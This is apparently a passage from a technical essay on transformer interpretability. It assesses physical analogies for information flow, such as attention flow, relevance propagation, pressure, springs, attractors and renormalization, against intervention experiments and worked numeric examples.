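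One of these assumptions is that signals from different paths never cancel. Suppose the network in the example turns word X into a value of +6 on the first path and −5 on the second. The contributions are then 0.30 × 6 = 1.8 and 0.36 × −5 = −1.8, which cancel, so X has no effect even though it has the highest score on both measures.

Even on a single path, the contribution is the weight multiplied by the value, so a weight of 0.9 on a value of zero contributes nothing. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* gives the opposite case, in which a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore measures the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight. This accounts for the size of the value, but a length has no sign, so it cannot show that two contributions cancel.

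*Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) accounts for attention's effect on the output. One version sets the capacity of each pipe to the attention weight times its gradient, and replaces negative products with zero. Pipes cannot have negative capacity, so attention that lowers the output is left out. In the IOI circuit, a negative name mover that lowers the logit of "Mary" by attending to that name would add nothing to the flow.

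The blog post *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* describes a small transformer that looks up a bit at a given memory address. Flipping the bit at that address changed the answer about 99.5% of the time, and flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5% of the time. With a small memory, the attention maps showed the lookup clearly. With a larger one, the final query's attention barely concentrated on the right cell for most addresses, although the model still read that cell. Patching the residual stream one layer and position at a time showed the bit's route from its cell towards the output position.

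### Relevance as an account that must balance

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) makes conservation a rule of the analysis. It starts from the score of the predicted token or class and passes it backwards, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it. The shares in every layer must add up to the same score, a principle that *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes for language models:

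$$\sum_j R^{(\ell)}_j=f(x)\quad\text{for every layer }\ell$$

Here $R^{(\ell)}_j$ is the share of unit *j* in layer ℓ, and *f*(*x*) is the score. Nothing in the network enforces this equation, and more than one set of shares can satisfy it. Suppose the output is a product *ab*, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3:

| Rule | Share of *a* | Share of *b* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 6 | 6 | 12 |
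| Equal split | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Treat *b* as a constant | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The last two rules conserve the output of 6 but assign different amounts to *b*. Setting either factor to zero removes all 6. The first rule assigns that full amount to each factor, so it doesn't conserve the output.

Attention multiplies a weight by a value, so it raises exactly this problem. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed that activation times gradient breaks conservation in attention heads, and breaks it more severely in normalization. If ε is the small constant that prevents division by zero, the relevance that survives a normalization is

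$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon+\text{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

Doubling a normalization's whole input leaves its output almost unchanged, so the first-order effects of the input's entries nearly cancel. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, those effects add up to only 0.001% of the normalized output.

Ali and colleagues restore the balance by treating the attention weights and the normalization's divisor as constants. Their method did better than the alternatives in most of their tests, which added or removed parts of the input in order of relevance. But it assigns components no relevance for their effect on where a head attends. The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit work mainly by changing the name movers' queries, so the method would assign them no relevance for their main effect, which path patching detects easily.

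Conservation gives the scores a unit, since a share of 2 in a logit of 6 is a third of an actual output. The sum also serves as a check on the method. When *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) extended existing LRP rules to five image models they weren't designed for, the relevance fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times too large. Only the failed sum exposed the error, because the resulting maps still pointed to the right object; even a map that sums to zero has a highest point. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) similarly argues that relevance doesn't add up to the output if the share belonging to the vectors that encode word position is left out.

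Checking that an account balances can therefore show that no entry is missing, but not which of two balanced accounts predicts the effect of an ablation.

### Information flow without a fluid

*Information Flow in Computational Systems* (Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, 2019) defines flow by which connections carry information about a chosen message, such as which of two images an animal sees. This definition doesn't assume that information behaves like a fluid.

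The obvious definition, that a connection carries a message if its signal depends statistically on the message, misses messages that connections carry only jointly. Suppose the message *M* is a random bit and *Z* is another, independent random bit. One connection's signal is *Z*, and a second connection's signal is *M* ⊕ *Z*, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Each signal is 1 half of the time whatever the message is, so neither depends on *M*, and by this definition neither connection carries it. But a unit that receives both signals can recover *M* exactly.

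Their definition instead counts a connection as carrying the message if its signal depends on *M* once the signals on some set of other connections are known:

$$I\big(M;\,X(E)\mid X(\mathcal{E}')\big)>0 \quad\text{for some set } \mathcal{E}'$$

This definition guarantees an unbroken path from the input to any output that depends on the message, but whether a connection carries a flow no longer depends on that connection alone. Water in a pipe is different, because it isn't changed by what someone pours into another pipe. In one of the paper's examples, a connection carries a bit *M*₂ unchanged from one step to the next, while a unit elsewhere in the network computes *M*₁ ⊕ *M*₂. From then on, the first connection also counts as carrying information about *M*₁, because anyone who knows *M*₁ ⊕ *M*₂ can work out *M*₁ from *M*₂.

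Even a sound definition of flow may not predict what an intervention will do. In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021) give two counterexamples. A neuron may carry a great deal of information about a message *M* but have outgoing weights of zero, so removing it changes nothing. Another neuron's output *W* may be independent of *M* but control whether *M* gets through. If the next neuron computes max(0, *M* + *W*), it outputs *M* when *W* is 0 and zero when *W* is −2, so fixing *W* changes how the output depends on *M*.

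To see how often this matters, they trained small networks, measured the flow of information about the right answer on each connection, and removed the connections one at a time. If flow predicts importance, more flow should go with a larger fall in accuracy, which means a negative correlation:

| Task | Hidden neurons | Correlation, first layer measured | Correlation, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
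| Artificial data | 3 | −0.35 | −0.20 |
| Predicting income | 3 | −0.77 | −0.11 |
| Predicting income | 6 | −0.57 | −0.04 |
| Recognizing digits | 30 | −0.12 | +0.03 |

Flow predicted the effects of removing a connection in the early layers of the smallest networks, but hardly at all in the largest. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that a single connection in the largest networks matters too little to have a measurable effect. Flow was more useful for choosing several targets together. On the artificial data, weakening the parts that carried much information about a protected attribute and little about the right answer reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 2 points.

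Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much information different sets of neurons pass from input to output. In a digit-recognition network assembled from ten separate parts, this measure explained at least 75% of the variance in the damage from removing those sets. In an ordinary network with the same 20 hidden neurons, it explained at least 45%. They attribute the difference to information being spread over many neurons. Redundancy also limits the method, because a neuron can pass on information that other neurons carry too, and removing it then does no harm.

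### Pressure and shared normalization

The pressure picture's prediction that a blocked signal will find another channel holds for water only under certain conditions. If a pump supplies a fixed amount of water to two equal pipes, closing one doubles the flow in the other, but if the pump holds the pressure constant, the flow in the other pipe doesn't change. The prediction of full compensation depends on a fixed total supply, and a transformer has no fixed total for its components to deliver. Self-repair is usually partial, and on some tokens it exceeds the loss.

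Normalization is the closest real counterpart of a common pressure. All components that read from one position in a layer receive the stream divided by the same number, whichever direction they read. For simplicity, suppose this number is the length of the stream. Component A writes (3, 0), B writes (0, 4) and C writes (−3, 0):

| Active components | Stream | Length | Signal from B after normalization |
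|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.8 |
| B | (0, 4) | 4 | 1.0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 4) | 4 | 1.0 |
| B and C | (−3, 4) | 5 | 0.8 |

Removing A from the first row strengthens B's signal by 25%, although A and B share no direction. This part of the pressure picture is accurate, since the squares of the normalized coordinates always add up to a fixed total of 1.

But the effect can have the wrong sign. In the third row, A had been cancelling C, so removing A makes the stream longer and weakens B's signal by 20%. Rescaling also multiplies the whole stream by one factor, so unlike rerouting, it can't send more to a backup than to any other component that reads at that position. Each token position has its own divisor, and the change doesn't affect earlier layers. Estimates of how much repair comes from rescaling differ widely between studies, as discussed in the section on compensation.

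### Sums that change when a term is removed

For small displacements, the response of springs to two forces is the sum of their responses to each. Transformers need not respond to interventions this way, though many people expect them to because the residual stream is a sum. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note by the computer scientist John Hewitt, explains why. The state at a late layer is the sum of everything that earlier layers have written, but an intervention at layer *q* changes all the terms from layers after *q*, because those layers compute them from the altered stream.

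A two-component example is enough to show the problem. The stream starts at *x* = 1, component A adds 2, and component B then adds −max(0, *x* − 1):

| | Start | A | B | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| A ablated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sum is exact in both rows. In the first row, ablating A leaves the final state at 1, whereas subtracting A's contribution would give a prediction of −1.

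Hewitt also points out that linearity in this weak sense doesn't require residual connections. In a network without them, the last state is 1 times the output of the last layer plus 0 times the output of every other layer. This is also a weighted sum, but nothing about the network's behavior follows from it. He argues that evidence that steering works has to come from experiments, since the architecture doesn't guarantee it. He doesn't dispute that adding vectors to the stream often steers models successfully, or that residual connections may make functions that can be steered this way easier to learn.

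### Springs push back

Springs and connected vessels also obey a law of reciprocity. Suppose one spring joins a weight to a wall, and another joins a second weight to the first. If a force on the first weight moves the second by 1 centimetre, the same force on the second moves the first by 1 centimetre. Likewise, adding water to either of two connected vessels raises the level in both.

Suppose component B in a later layer outputs twice the activation of component A. Raising A by 1 raises B by 2, but raising B by 1 doesn't change A, because a forward pass runs in one direction. The pairwise interaction *E*(A,B) and the covariance behind susceptibilities are symmetric, but only because their formulas give the same value when their two arguments are swapped.

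When a model generates text, its late and early layers form a loop. The last layer's output determines the next token, which enters the first layer at the next position, so a late component can affect an early one a step later. Little information passes back this way. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so one token carries at most 15.6 bits, while the residual stream at the same position has 768 coordinates. If the model always picks the most likely token, a disturbance that doesn't change this choice has no effect on early layers. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover deal with loops by giving each unit a separate copy for every time step, so that influence only runs forward in time. The same method works for generated text.

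During training, influence also runs backwards, because the update to an early layer's weights depends on the layers above it. Experiments that perturb a trained network hold those weights fixed, so they do not measure this influence.

### Waves, attractors and depth as time

Two writes to the residual stream can cancel, as water waves can. But gentle waves pass through each other unchanged, while a later component may react to the combined signal in a new way. Unlike waves, signals in the network don't reflect off the last layer, and they don't take longer to travel farther through the text. An attention head can fetch information from the previous word or from a word 1,000 positions back within the same layer.

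The case for treating depth as time is stronger. Each layer adds an increment to a running state, much as a moving object changes position a little at each moment. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) measured the residual stream twice per layer across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, for 1,000 passages of text. Most of the stream's 4,096 coordinates changed gradually, with correlations above 0.8 between successive measurements even in the early layers.

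They also looked for attractors, which are states or paths that a system returns to after a push. They laid a grid of points over the two dimensions in which the stream varied most, converted each point into a full state, and inserted it at various depths while the model processed a fixed sentence. After insertions at layers 7, 15 and 23, the stream tended to return towards its normal path. After insertions at layer 0, it often ended up far away, and insertions at layer 31 had an even more drastic effect.

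Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the network may correct its own errors, most robustly in its lower layers, although the results of insertions at layer 0 do not fit this. Self-correction would be consistent with the stable regions found in other studies. But the inserted states differed in only two dimensions and had average values in the other 4,094, so a return within the plane of those two dimensions does not show that the model recovered the information specific to the sentence. Fernando and Guitchounts also note that these insertions may not reflect how a model responds to subtler changes.

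Their evidence for rotation is weaker. They plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change from layer to layer, and found that the points circled 10.74 times on average through the network. But any value that rises and falls will circle in such a plot, because the point moves right while the rate of change is positive and left while it is negative. When they shuffled the order of the layers, the average dropped to about zero. That would happen if they shuffled the finished points without recomputing the rates of change, since even random numbers circle when the rates are computed from their sequence. The rotations may therefore reflect ordinary rises and falls in the coordinates.

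The larger difficulty is that attractors and chaos describe what happens when a system follows the same rule for a long time. A forward pass through this model ends after 32 layers, and each layer has its own weights. If ten layers each halve a displacement, about a thousandth of it remains. We could expect it to keep shrinking if every layer followed the same rule, but in a transformer an eleventh layer might multiply it by 1,024 and restore its original size. Disturbances measured in the DeepSeek model described earlier did change behaviour with depth, growing at first, then levelling off and then shrinking.

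Chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially, makes more sense as a description of text generation, because the model applies the same weights at every step for as long as the text continues. Even so, text generation is only partly like a chaotic physical system. In a physical system a small difference grows continuously, but in the DeepSeek model it usually did not grow until the choice of a token changed.

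### Renormalization

Physicists use renormalization to work out which details of a system matter at a larger scale. In a magnet, they can replace each small block of spins with a single spin that follows the majority, then repeat this with the new spins. Differences that grow with each repetition are called relevant, and those that fade are called irrelevant.

The essay *Renormalization Redux* suggests that the layers of a network do something similar, for example when an image model combines detectors for curves into a detector for cats. The theory works best for networks much wider than they are deep. A commenter asked whether it assumes that all parts of a network are roughly alike, and whether such a theory could explain a tiger, whose organs do different jobs. The authors replied that they want to go beyond uniform systems, and gave the example of impure metals, where physicists treat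 nearby impurities individually and the rest as statistical noise.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into a research programme and acknowledges its limits. It does not claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense. A magnet has a natural scale, the distance between spins, but researchers still have to find one for networks. Zooming out is also not guaranteed to lead to the fixed points that make the method so powerful in physics.

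They hope the picture will lead to a guarantee that no change confined to the irrelevant directions can shift a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount ε. This would be far more useful than the picture alone, but it is hard to achieve. Researchers cannot just discard the directions in which activations vary least, because a later component may amplify them. Suppose activations typically vary by 10 along one direction and by 0.01 along another, and a later component multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 5,000. The second direction then moves the output by 50 and the first by 10. Greenspan and colleagues therefore define relevance by how much a direction contributes to the behaviour of interest. A guarantee would also have to cover joint perturbations, since each of the two weight rows in DNABERT-2 looked unimportant until Tzanakakis and colleagues removed both.

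### A test for analogies

A single experiment could refute the proposed guarantee but not most of these pictures. This suggests judging any physical analogy by whether it predicts a response that nobody has measured yet, precisely enough that some results would count against it.

Attention flow is a useful picture on the verb task, where scores computed without any intervention predicted which words would matter when replaced. Picturing the layers as connected by springs is misleading, because it implies that perturbing a later layer will change an earlier one in the same forward pass, which can't happen.

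The pressure picture is harder to test because it can accommodate almost any result. In the IOI circuit, removing the three name movers lowers the logit difference by far less than they directly contribute to it, as the picture suggests. If an experimenter removes the eight backups too, the picture allows for a small loss, if the remaining heads take over, or a large one, if their channels are already full. The formula for normalization is easier to test because it predicts how much of the loss rescaling will offset, given the stream's scale before and after an ablation and the remaining direct contributions to a logit.
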